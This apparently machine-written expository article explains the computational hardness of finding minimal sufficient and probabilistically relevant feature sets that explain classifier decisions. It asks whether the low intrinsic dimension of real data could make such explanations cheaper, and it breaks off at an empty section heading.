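# Low intrinsic dimension of real data and the cost of explaining classifiers

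## Sufficient feature sets, relevance and intrinsic dimension

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed number of classes. One way to explain a single decision is to find a small part of the input that determines the class whatever the rest contains. There are proofs that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm finds the smallest such part for every neural network and every input. Those proofs let the rest of the input take any value that a computer can store. Real photographs and texts make up only a tiny fraction of these possible inputs, and many statisticians think that far fewer numbers would describe them than their files contain. Whether this reduces the computation needed to explain a classifier is a question that involves logic, complexity theory and geometry, which each have their own vocabulary.

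### Sufficient sets

An input has n features, which are separate values such as the pixel values of a photograph or the answers on a form. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest setting, where each feature and the class are either 0 or 1. A classifier is then a function f from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}. Let x be the input whose decision needs explaining, and let S be a set of features. A completion is an input y that agrees with x on S and may differ elsewhere. S is a sufficient set if f(y) = f(x) for every completion y.

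Barceló and colleagues illustrate the idea with a journal that rejects papers by machine. An author asks why, and the editor replies that the journal rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. Page count and font size form a sufficient feature set.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. The input is a string of eight bits, and f returns 1 if the string contains three consecutive zeros. In x = 11000111, the zeros are at positions 3, 4 and 5, counting from the left. If those three bits are fixed, the decision stays the same for all 32 settings of the other five, so {3, 4, 5} is sufficient. If all 256 strings count as possible inputs, no smaller set is sufficient, because when any of the three zeros is left free, setting every free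 bit to 1 gives a string with at most two zeros, which changes the decision.

The literature uses several terms for these sets, with slightly different meanings. A "sufficient set" need not be small, and a "sufficient reason", as Barceló and colleagues use the term, may contain superfluous features. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses "sufficient reason" only for sets with no superfluous features. Such sets are also called "abductive explanations" or, for Boolean classifiers, "PI-explanations", after the prime implicants of logic.

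### Minimum and subset-minimal

The whole input is always sufficient, so only small sufficient sets are of interest. "Small" has two meanings. A sufficient set is minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. It is subset-minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. Every minimum set is subset-minimal, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, but a subset-minimal set may not be minimum.

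The string 10011111 has a subset-minimal sufficient set that is one feature larger than the smallest sufficient set. The string's longest run of zeros has length two, so f returns 0, and a sufficient set has to prevent three zeros in a row from appearing anywhere. It must therefore fix a 1 among every three neighbouring positions. The set {1, 4, 7} does this with three features. The set {1, 4, 5, 8} does it with four, and it is subset-minimal because dropping any one of them leaves three neighbouring positions without a fixed 1.

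A subset-minimal set is also easier to find than a minimum one. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gives a procedure for finding a subset-minimal set in which the number of sufficiency checks grows only linearly with the number of features. It starts with all the features, tries dropping each in turn, and makes the drop permanent if the remaining features are still sufficient. On 10011111, the procedure ends at {1, 4, 7} if it goes from left to right, but at {1, 4, 5, 8} if it starts with positions 6 and 7. The result depends on the order, and the procedure doesn't show which order leads to the smallest set. Finding a minimum set requires a search across all the subset-minimal ones, as *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out, and their number can be enormous.

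### Relevance

Sufficiency in this strict sense often asks too much. Wäldchen and colleagues give the case of image classifiers, where changing a small region of the picture (an "adversarial patch") can flip the decision. A sufficient set then has to cover a large part of the image to keep such patches out, however small the object that led to the classification. Their remedy is to tolerate a few bad completions. Draw y at random, and call S a δ-relevant set for x if

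P(f(y) = f(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

Here y_S = x_S means that y agrees with x on S, so the left-hand side is the share of random completions that leave the decision unchanged. Wäldchen and colleagues draw y uniformly from {0,1}ⁿ. Bassan and colleagues state the same condition for an arbitrary distribution over inputs, which will matter when the inputs are real data. Setting δ = 1 recovers the strict notion.

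For 11000111, with all 256 strings equally likely, fixing only the zeros at positions 3 and 4 preserves the decision in 50 of the 64 completions, or about 78%. The pair is therefore δ-relevant at δ = 0.75, and a user who accepts that threshold needs one fewer feature.

Adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, and the dropping procedure relies on this, but adding a feature to a δ-relevant set can make it no longer δ-relevant. With no positions fixed, 107 of the 256 strings contain three consecutive zeros, so a random string gets the same decision as 11000111 with probability 0.42. Fixing position 1 at its value of 1 lowers this probability to 47/128, or 0.37, because the run of zeros then has one place fewer to appear. So a δ-relevant set may contain a much smaller δ-relevant set even when no single feature can be removed from it, and checking one removal at a time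 can miss the smaller set.

### The complexity classes in plain words

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the problem's description. For explanation problems, that description includes both the classifier and the input. The eight-bit classifier is small enough to be easy to explain, but the classes below concern algorithms that must handle every classifier of a given type, such as every neural network.

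P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Running a network on one input takes polynomial time. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check quickly. "Is there a completion that changes the decision?" is in NP because the completion itself is the proof. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is S sufficient?" is in coNP because one completion with the other class proves that the answer is "no". A "yes" may have no proof shorter than a check of all the completions, of which there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ when k features are fixed.

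Looking for a small sufficient set means asking whether there is a set of at most k features such that the decision stays the same for all completions. Questions of the form "there is ... such that for all ..." make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Equivalently, these are the questions an NP algorithm could solve if it had an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in a single step. Barceló and colleagues place the problem of finding a minimum sufficient set for a neural network in this class.

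Questions about probabilities require counting. The class #P consists of questions whose answer is a number of solutions, such as "how many completions have class 1?" PP is its yes-or-no counterpart, and a typical PP question is whether more than half of all inputs have some property. NP^PP again adds a choice, by asking whether there is a set of features such that most completions keep the decision. Here "most" means a share of at least δ, and the class is the same for any δ strictly between 0 and 1.

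The standard example for NP^PP is E-MAJSAT. Given a logical formula in n variables, the task is to find values of the first k under which most settings of the others make the formula true. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, explain the class using the two extreme values of k. When k = n, the problem is ordinary satisfiability, the classic NP problem, because no variables are left to count over. When k = 0, the solver only has to decide whether most settings make the formula true. For k in between, a solver has to choose values for the first k variables and count over the rest for each choice. Finding a δ-relevant set also combines choosing and counting, except that the solver chooses which features to fix and takes their values from x.

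*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) orders the classes as NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP. Since a PP oracle can also solve NP problems, Σ₂ᵖ lies inside NP^PP. Nobody has proved that any of these classes differs from P, though nearly everyone in the field believes they do. A problem is "hard" for a class if an efficient solution to it would yield one for every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Both terms describe the worst case, not how often hard instances occur.

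### Ambient dimension, intrinsic dimension and support

Suppose a camera photographs a mug on a turntable while a lamp slides along a rail. Each photograph has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. This is the ambient dimension, which equals the number of features n. Only the angle of the mug and the position of the lamp change, so those two numbers are enough to identify each photograph. Turning the mug moves the point along a curve, and sliding the lamp as well sweeps that curve into a surface. The intrinsic dimension d of this collection is therefore 2.

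A surface of this kind is a manifold. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define it as a smooth object in which every point has a neighbourhood that d coordinates describe. The coordinates only need to work locally, so a cylinder in ordinary space has d = 2 although no flat sheet matches the whole of it, and a helix has d = 1 although it winds through all three directions. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data lie on or near such an object with d far below n. In the exact form of the hypothesis, the data lie on the manifold, and the distribution that produces them puts all of its probability there. The support of the distribution, roughly the region where its probability lies, is then contained in the manifold.

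Box-counting dimension, another definition of dimension, measures how quickly the number of small boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink. Halving the side of the boxes multiplies their number by about 2 for a curve, 4 for a surface, and 2ᵈ for a set of dimension d. On a manifold, this definition agrees with the count of coordinates, as Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux point out. It also links low dimension to a short list of representative points that an algorithm can use.

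Real photographs don't come from a controlled turntable, so d has to be estimated. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimate that d is between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at the same 150,528 values per image. They repeat two informal reasons for expecting a low number. Small changes in brightness or contrast turn any photograph into others much like it, and pixels drawn at random almost never form a picture of anything. Such a random image is an off-manifold input, meaning one that a computer can store but the data source would not produce. If S covers the left half of a photograph and random values fill the right half, the completion is almost certainly off-manifold too.

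### When only some strings can occur

Now suppose the source produces only eight-bit strings that have a single run of two or three zeros and are otherwise all ones. A run of two can start at seven positions and a run of three at six, which makes 13 strings. The classifier and the input, 11000111, are the same as before, but completions must now come from these 13 strings.

If the zeros at positions 3 and 5 are fixed, position 4 must also be zero because every allowed string has a single run of zeros, and the run has length three. These two positions are therefore sufficient, and no other pair is. If position 5 is not fixed, the string with zeros at only positions 3 and 4 is also possible, and f returns 0 on it. If position 3 is not fixed, the same is true of the string with zeros at only positions 4 and 5. The zero at position 4, which was necessary when all 256 strings were allowed, is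 now redundant.

The ranking of the pairs also changes. The table gives the probability that the decision for 11000111 stays the same, first with all 256 strings equally likely and then with only the 13 strings.

| Positions held | All 256 strings | The 13 strings |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 |

Under the uniform distribution, two adjacent zeros predict the value of f better than two zeros with a gap between them, because a third zero can be on either side of the adjacent pair. Among the 13 strings, two zeros with a gap between them determine the value of f. The function is the same in both columns, so neither column describes it better.

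Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, proved in general that any sufficient set for the unrestricted problem remains sufficient when some inputs are impossible, and that part of it sometimes becomes superfluous. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "the patient received A and did not receive B" shrinks to "the patient received A". The reduction can be arbitrarily large. For example, if a 1 in the first feature forces a 1 in all the others, a reason that mentions n features can shrink to a reason that mentions one.

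It can also be nothing. For 10011111, which is among the 13, the minimum is three features with or without the restriction. This input is a useful check on a tempting guess. Each of the 13 strings has a description in two numbers, the position where the run starts and its length, and it would be neat if two features always sufficed for the same reason. They do not. (A finite list of strings is not a manifold, so the comparison with intrinsic dimension is loose, but the guess fails all the same.)

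Gorji and Rubin also showed how to turn the restricted problem back into an ordinary one. To explain a decision of class 1, they replace f with a classifier that returns 1 on every impossible input and agrees with f on the rest, then allow all completions again. The sufficient sets stay the same. This fails if the new classifier returns 0 on impossible inputs. Every single-bit change to 11000111 then alters the decision, because no other string on the list with a run of three differs from it in just one place, and the smallest sufficient set becomes all eight features. The smallest sufficient set for the same input and classifier can therefore have two, three or eight features, depending only on how one treats impossible strings.

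That conversion takes little computation if someone can write the restriction as a formula, and it produces a standard problem about a more complicated classifier. In the eight-bit case, the restriction makes each check shorter, since it covers at most 13 strings, but there are still 256 candidate sets to choose from. For photographs, nobody has a list of the possible inputs, so the data manifold is used instead. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that the distribution of inputs can strongly affect how hard a model is to explain, so restricting the inputs may also change the difficulty. The restriction can make the sufficient set smaller, and the next question is whether it also makes that set easier to find.

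## What the hardness theorems prove and which inputs they range over

How hard it is to find a minimum sufficient set depends first on the type of classifier. Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons, decision trees and multilayer perceptrons, allowing every string in {0,1}ⁿ as an input. A perceptron adds the weights of the features that equal 1 and returns class 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a class. A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network made of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative result with zero.

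| Problem | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the completions in class 1 | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

For a perceptron, sorting the features by weight is enough to find the minimum set. Suppose the weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 6, and all four features equal 1, so the total is 11. Freeing a feature can lower the total by its weight, so the decision holds as long as the free weights add up to at most 5. Fixing only the first feature leaves a weight of 6 free, which is too much, while fixing the first two leaves 3. For any number of fixed features, fixing the heaviest ones leaves the least weight free, so an algorithm only has to try the heaviest feature, then the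 two heaviest, and so on. Negative weights and features at 0 need only a change of sign.

For a decision tree, checking a set of features is easy, because one can follow every branch that agrees with the fixed features and see whether they all end in the same class. Barceló and colleagues proved that choosing the set is hard by a reduction from dominating set, an NP-complete problem in which one picks a few nodes of a graph so that every other node is next to a picked one. For a multilayer perceptron, even checking is coNP-complete, since such a network can simulate any logic circuit, and choosing the set raises the complexity to Σ₂ᵖ.

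The dropping procedure for subset-minimal sets runs in polynomial time on a decision tree, and on a network it requires answering roughly n coNP questions. But the set it finds may be very large. Suppose f returns 1 if the first feature is 1 or if all the other features are 1. For the input of all ones, the first feature alone is sufficient, but the other n − 1 features also form a subset-minimal set. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Certification with an NP oracle*, give a stronger example, in which every input has a sufficient set of roughly log n features, but one input also has a subset-minimal set of size proportional to n.

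### Allowing a few bad completions

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a circuit and an input have a δ-relevant set of at most k features is NP^PP-complete for every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1. The result therefore still applies if a user accepts a lenient threshold such as 0.6.

Wäldchen and colleagues start their proof from E-MAJSAT, where the solver chooses values for the first k variables. In the explanation problem, the solver chooses which features to fix, so they give each of the k variables a twin. In the input x, the original is 0 and the twin is 1, so fixing the original amounts to choosing 0 and fixing the twin amounts to choosing 1. Completions that give an original and its twin different values would distort the count, so an extra random bit flips the classifier's output on them half of the time. Their outputs then split evenly and can't change the majority.

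The solver might still fix some of the remaining variables, which E-MAJSAT doesn't allow. The proof therefore replaces each of these variables with the parity of three new features (whether an odd number of them are 1), so that fixing one or two of the three reveals nothing about the parity. Finally, the proof adds features of known probability to the classifier, which moves the threshold from one half to the desired δ.

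### Why an approximate answer is hard too

Wäldchen and colleagues also proved that approximating the minimum is hard, which matters because few users need the exact minimum. An explanation with 12 pixels would usually do as well as one with 10. For any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set size within a factor n^(1−α) of the minimum, unless P = NP. Returning all n features is always within a factor n of the minimum, so the theorem rules out nearly every improvement on that guarantee.

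The proof uses satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some setting of a formula's variables makes it true. For example, given a formula Φ with 100 variables and δ = 0.9, the construction replaces each variable with ten copies joined by "and", so a variable counts as true only if all ten copies are 1. The classifier f returns 1 if the resulting formula is true or if 1,000,001 further features are all 1. The input to be explained is all ones, so the further features make f return 1 whatever Φ is.

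If some assignment makes Φ true, we can fix all ten copies of each variable that is true in that assignment and leave all other features free. The fixed variables are then true in every completion. A free variable is true only if its ten random copies are all 1, which has probability 1/1024, so the chance that any of up to 100 free variables is true is below 10%. In more than 90% of completions, the variables therefore match the satisfying assignment and f returns 1. This requires fixing at most 1,000 features.

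If no assignment makes Φ true, f can return 1 only if every feature in the long block is 1. A set of 1,000,000 features or fewer leaves at least one feature of that block free, and a free feature is 0 half of the time. f then returns 1 in at most half of the completions, which is below the required 90%. Every 0.9-relevant set therefore has more than 1,000,000 features.

An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum would return at most 1,000,000 in the satisfiable case and more than that in the unsatisfiable case, so it would solve SAT. The same argument works if the block's length is any fixed power of the formula's size. A longer block widens the gap between the two cases, and Wäldchen and colleagues choose a length at which the gap exceeds n^(1−α).

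The construction works only because fixing more features can make a set less relevant. If satisfying Φ requires some variable to be false, fixing that variable's ten copies makes the variable true and may stop the assignment from satisfying Φ. The solver must therefore choose which variables to fix, which is the same as finding a satisfying assignment. Wäldchen and colleagues call this possible loss of relevance essential to their proof and compare it to a picture of a cat and a dog, where revealing more of the dog makes the class "cat" less certain.

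With strict sufficiency (δ = 1), adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so a different proof is needed. Blanc and colleagues gave one in a 2022 paper, showing that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to tell a circuit and input with a sufficient set of k features from a circuit and input whose sufficient sets all have more than k·n^(1−ε) features, for any constant ε above 0. They start from the problem of finding a string a with few ones such that a circuit C(a, b) returns 1 for every b. If all the bits of a and b become features and the explained input is all ones, then fixing features of a amounts to choosing where a has its ones. To prevent a small set from being sufficient because it fixes bits of b instead, they make each bit of b a function of many new features, such as their parity, so that controlling even one bit of b would take more features than the set may contain.

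The same paper has a more hopeful result about a weaker target. Let C be the size of the minimum sufficient set for the classifier's worst input, meaning the input for which that size is largest. Given an NP oracle, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds, for any input x, a sufficient set whose size is at most proportional to C⁵. Engineers often use SAT solvers, which are fast on many practical formulas, in place of such an oracle. If every solver call were fast, this algorithm would be fast too, but getting close to the minimum for the particular x would remain intractable even if each call took a single step. The result is of limited use because C⁵ grows quickly. When C = 10, C⁵ is already 100,000, which is two thirds of the number of values in a typical ImageNet input.

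### Checking a set and choosing one

Finding a δ-relevant set involves checking candidate sets and choosing among them. For δ below 1, nearly all the difficulty is in choosing. Deciding exactly whether the share of unchanged decisions reaches δ is PP-hard, but only because the share can be extremely close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduced a gap γ. The check must return "yes" if the share is at least δ and "no" if it is below δ − γ, and may return either answer in between.

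Sampling solves this version. The algorithm draws ⌈2 ln 3/γ²⌉ random completions, runs the classifier on each, and returns "yes" if the share that keep the decision is at least δ − γ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, the answer is right with probability at least 2/3. This takes 220 completions for γ = 0.1 and 21,973 for γ = 0.01. Reducing the chance of error to one in a million takes 2,764 completions at γ = 0.1. The number of completions doesn't depend on n, so checking a set of pixels takes no more runs of the network for a large photograph than for a small one.

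With the gap, the problem drops from NP^PP to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The NP part, choosing the set, remains. The approximation theorem also holds with the gap, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can make that choice even approximately. Trying every candidate is infeasible, because 150,528 features have more than 10⁴⁵ subsets of size ten.

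This limits what low-dimensional data could contribute. Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent draws from any distribution, so 220 completions would still be enough if they had to be realistic. Checking with a gap therefore already takes few classifier runs, and requiring realistic completions could make it more work, since a plausible photograph with a given left half is harder to produce than random bits. For δ below 1, any large saving would have to come from choosing the set. Strict sufficiency leaves more to gain, because checking is also hard. A single bad completion among 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ makes a set insufficient, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

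For decision trees, too, each set is easy to check exactly, because counting completions is easy. But Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that finding a minimum δ-relevant set is hard at every fixed δ, unless P = NP. When δ is part of the input, even finding a subset-minimal set is hard. Dropping features one at a time finds a subset-minimal set at δ = 1, but at lower δ it can miss smaller sets. In one of their examples, a tree has three features that together preserve the decision with certainty. Removing any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2, but removing all three gives 5/8. For δ = 5/8, the smallest relevant set is therefore empty, but the dropping procedure can't reach it because removing any single feature first takes the probability below the threshold.

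*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies nearest-neighbour classifiers, which consist only of their training data. The simplest version gives an input the class of the closest training example. With straight-line distance, checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes polynomial time, but finding a minimum sufficient set is still NP-hard. In the proof, the features are the nodes of a graph and the explained input is all zeros. Each edge contributes one training example of the other class, with large values at the edge's two end nodes and zeros elsewhere, and two examples of the input's own class, each with one of those two values made small.

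If a set fixes neither end of an edge, a completion can land on the example of the other class. If it fixes either end at zero, an example of the input's own class is always closer. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets of nodes that touch every edge, and finding the smallest such set is NP-complete. So a classifier defined by a modest list of data points can be hard to explain, at least when completions may lie anywhere in space.

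### All classifiers, all explained inputs, all completions

The theorems rule out any polynomial-time algorithm that works for every classifier of a given type and every input x to be explained. The definition of a sufficient or δ-relevant set also ranges over all completions of x. Restricting to real data affects the classifiers, the explained inputs and the completions differently, and arguments about low dimension easily go wrong if they confuse the three.

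The classifiers in the proofs are artificial networks that encode logical formulas, and there is no particular reason to expect training on photographs to produce anything like them. But restricting the size or shape of the network doesn't rule them out. A unit that computes 1 minus the sum of its binary inputs, and replaces negative results with zero, returns 1 if all the inputs are 0 and 0 otherwise. Any logic circuit can be built from such units, using only −1 and 1 as weights and biases. The SAT construction fits into a few layers because a longer formula makes the layers wider without adding more of them. Wäldchen and colleagues note that a fixed number of layers and bounded weights are enough for their hard instances, and Barceló and colleagues report that their hardness results hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

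Barceló and colleagues found that depth affects a different explanation problem, identifying the fewest feature changes that flip the decision. Under an assumption about finer complexity classes and a limit on the digits in each weight, this problem is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. They have no such result for sufficient sets.

Real data restrict classifiers only indirectly. The manifold hypothesis concerns where photographs lie, but a network trained on them is still defined on every possible input. Concluding that trained networks are easier to explain than the networks in the proofs requires a further premise about which functions training produces. Some restrictions on classifiers do make the problem tractable. For decision trees, Arenas and colleagues found that minimum δ-relevant sets can be computed in polynomial time if each subtree shares only a bounded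 number of features with the rest of the tree. That condition is on the tree's structure, and one would have to show separately that trees trained on low-dimensional data meet it.

Restricting the explained inputs to real data does not by itself make the problem easier. This is a deduction from the SAT construction, not a published theorem. In that construction, the explained input is always the all-ones string. To explain another string z instead, we can add a layer in front of the classifier that flips every bit where z is 0. This layer maps z to the all-ones string, keeps uniformly random completions uniformly random, and leaves the δ-relevant sets unchanged. If z is a real photograph written in bits, and such a photograph exists for each input size, the result is an equally hard family of problems in which every explained input is real.

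*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) addresses whether hard inputs are rare by giving an efficient algorithm for any classifier with binary features. For most inputs drawn uniformly at random, the algorithm finds a set of features that preserves the decision with high probability. The size of the set is bounded by a polynomial in the classifier's average complexity, which is the size of a minimum strictly sufficient set averaged over all inputs. The algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that, once fixed, does most to make the classifier's output stable when the other features change at random. This amounts to following a single path of a decision tree that approximates the classifier, without building the whole tree, which might be far too large to store.

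The algorithm doesn't contradict the hardness theorems because, as Blanc, Lange and Tan explain, it may fail on a small fraction of inputs, and its guarantee compares the size of its sets with the average over all inputs, not with the minimum for the input at hand. The SAT classifier illustrates both differences. In over 90% of random strings, none of the 100 variables has all ten of its copies at 1, and the long block is practically never all ones, so f has the same value on all these strings and the empty set is 0.9-relevant for each of them. All the difficulty is concentrated at the all-ones string, which is a rare exception.

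This offers little assurance for photographs, because they are a vanishing fraction of all strings. An algorithm that works on 99% of uniformly random inputs could fail on every photograph ever taken. The average complexity may also be large for image classifiers, since it is based on strictly sufficient sets, which have to cover much of an image to guard against adversarial patches. Blanc, Lange and Tan name the uniform distribution and binary features as the main limitation of their result. They don't think either is essential, and parts of their argument hold whenever the features are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

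"All explained inputs" here means that the algorithm must handle whichever single input it receives. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied a different requirement, that one set of features be sufficient for every input at once. For neural networks and decision trees, the smallest such set is easier to find than the smallest set for a single input, and for decision trees it takes only polynomial time. This is because there is only one subset-minimal set of this kind, which must therefore also be the smallest. It contains every feature that can affect the decision on some input, which for an image classifier could well be every pixel.

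Restricting the completions to real data has a more direct effect because it changes the problem itself. Wäldchen and colleagues proved their theorems for uniformly random completions, a choice they defend by arguing that realistic completions can hide a classifier's faults. They conjectured but didn't prove that the hardness carries over to many distributions concentrated around x. Their theorems don't establish whether the problem is hard or easy for other completions. Separate proofs establish hardness for completions that pass a context indicator, a second classifier that separates realistic from unrealistic inputs.

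For the SAT classifier, the difficulty can depend on which completions are allowed. Suppose that in the data, the 1,000,001 features of the long block are always either all 0 or all 1. Fixing one of them at 1 then fixes the entire block, and f returns 1 on every remaining completion. A minimum set now has at most one feature, whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so the gap that made the problem hard is gone. But if the only dependencies in the data are among features that f ignores, the instance is as hard as before. Even when the data have far fewer degrees of freedom than features, the difficulty therefore depends on which features are related and whether the classifier uses them.

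### Restrictions that depend on the data

Wäldchen and colleagues end their paper by considering how to avoid these hardness results. They argue that practical guarantees are infeasible as long as networks can represent arbitrary logical functions, so the problem has to be narrowed. Limits on depth and weights leave the hard instances in place, and limits strict enough to remove them would go against the idea of neural networks. They think the remaining option is to restrict the networks and inputs in subtler ways that depend on the actual structure of the training data. In 2021 they judged these restrictions "not yet well enough understood" and concluded that users have to rely on heuristics tested by experiment. Discussing their own results, Barceló and colleagues called for an analysis that focuses less on the worst case and identifies the parameters that determine how hard a class of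 models is to explain in practice. Intrinsic dimension is a natural candidate, although they don't mention it.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), the companion paper to Wäldchen and colleagues' work, names the same two options, heuristics or stronger restrictions, and uses a heuristic. It replaces the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a score between 0 and 1 and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. It draws completions from a Gaussian distribution with a mean and spread estimated from the training images, so the method does use the data, though a Gaussian is a crude model of photographs.

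One variant of this method also uses a simple form of low dimension. The method predicts the network's response to random completions by tracking the covariance matrix, which records how features vary together, from layer to layer. For the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, the full matrix would have nearly 23 billion entries. The variant approximates it by a matrix of low rank, as if the images varied in only a few directions, which greatly reduces the computation and memory needed to evaluate a given set of scores. The scores are still chosen by gradient descent, with no guarantee that the result is close to the minimum. In tests on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the method needed fewer features than established methods to bring the classifier's output close to its original value. This is evidence that the heuristic works on such images, but it does not show how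 far its sets are from the smallest ones.

Some later work does put a condition on the data. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) considers one program ("Merlin") that selects features from an input and another ("Arthur") that classifies the input from those features alone. It bounds how reliably the selected features indicate the true class, and the bound depends on a property of the dataset called asymmetric feature correlation. This correlation is high when features that are scattered over many examples of one class occur together in a few examples of the other. On such a dataset, Merlin and Arthur could together rely on uninformative features and still score well. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) treats this kind of deception as a computational problem. The 2022 bound shows that a measurable property of data can support a guarantee about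 how informative an explanation's features are, but it doesn't imply that a minimum set of features can be found quickly.

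## The case that low-dimensional data makes explanations cheaper to compute

If completions have to be realistic, a low intrinsic dimension limits how many different completions an input can have. This could reduce the computation explanations need in three ways. A few features might be enough to determine the whole input, a finite list of examples might replace the infinitely many completions, and an ordinary dataset might serve as that list. The arguments for the first two are deductions from standard geometry that apparently nobody has published as results about explanations. Published theorems and working programs support the third.

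### A few features determine a nearby input

In the photographs of the mug on the turntable, only the mug's angle and the lamp's position change. Suppose pixel A gets brighter by 3 units for each degree the mug turns and by 1 unit for each centimetre the lamp slides. The rates are 6 and 2 for pixel B, and 1 and 4 for pixel C. Fixing A and C determines the photograph, at least among nearby photographs, because any small movement of the mug, the lamp or both changes at least one of these pixels. Fixing A and B isn't enough, because turning the mug by one degree and sliding the lamp back by three centimetres leaves both unchanged.

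The same reasoning works in any dimension. The tangent space at x is the d-dimensional space of directions in which the data can move away from x. A basis for it can be written as a table with one row per feature and one column per basis direction. The table has rank d, so d of its rows are linearly independent. Let S be the features those rows correspond to. By the inverse function theorem, the values of the features in S determine each data point in some neighbourhood of x, so no other data point there agrees with x on S. S is therefore sufficient if completions must be realistic and near x.

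Given the tangent basis, one can easily find S by pivoting, a procedure that takes the largest row, removes its contribution from all the others, and repeats until it has d rows. This takes roughly nd² steps, or about 600,000 for the mug photographs, which contain more than ten billion pairs of pixel values. Pivoting requires the tangent basis, which one could estimate from neighbouring data points or take from a model that generates images.

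How near the completions must be depends on how sharply the manifold bends. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, measure this by the reach, the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A manifold that curves gently and never comes close to itself has a large reach. When the basis is orthonormal, the smallest singular value σ of the rows in S roughly measures how strongly the features in S respond to the direction of change that affects them least. Any other data point that agrees with x on S is at least 2τσ from x.

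Suppose such a point lies at distance r from x. The displacement from x to that point is zero on S, so it leaves the tangent space by at least σr. Herbert Federer showed that a displacement of length r between two points of the manifold leaves the tangent space by at most r²/2τ. Therefore σr ≤ r²/2τ, which gives r ≥ 2τσ. This bound is exact on a circle.

For photographs, the guaranteed distance can be short. If all n pixel values respond about equally to changes in the data, σ is at most √(k/n) for a set of k features. With two features out of 150,528, that is 0.0036, so the guarantee covers less than 1% of the reach. Raising σ to 0.1 would take at least 1,500 features. If the classifier returns the same class everywhere in the neighbourhood, the empty set is also sufficient there, so counting coordinates is only useful when the neighbourhood crosses a decision boundary.

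The argument fails once completions far from x count, because low intrinsic dimension then puts no limit on the size of the minimum sufficient set. An example is a row of n lamps that starts dark. The lamps light up one after another, each fading as the next comes on, and each is at some point bright while all the others are dark. Pictures of the row form a curve, so d = 1. The classifier reports whether any lamp is bright, and x is the dark row. If a set leaves out one lamp, the picture in which only that lamp is bright is a completion with the other class, so the only sufficient set contains all n lamps. If only completions near the start of the sequence count, the first lamp alone is enough.

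Results in the tradition of the topologist Hassler Whitney show that 2d + 1 numbers are enough to tell apart all points of a compact smooth d-dimensional manifold if each number is a generic linear projection, such as a sum of all the pixel values with random weights. A projection maps two points to the same place only if it collapses the line between them. Pairs of points have only 2d degrees of freedom, so a random projection to 2d + 1 dimensions has probability zero of collapsing any of these lines.

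However, each of these numbers depends on every pixel. Reading a single pixel means giving it weight 1 and all the others weight 0, and such weights are not generic. Three random weighted sums are enough to distinguish all the lamp pictures, but the exact brightness of n − 1 lamps is not always enough. An explanation based on weighted sums over the whole image would also not be a set of features in the sense used by the hardness theorems.

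### Checking a set against a finite list

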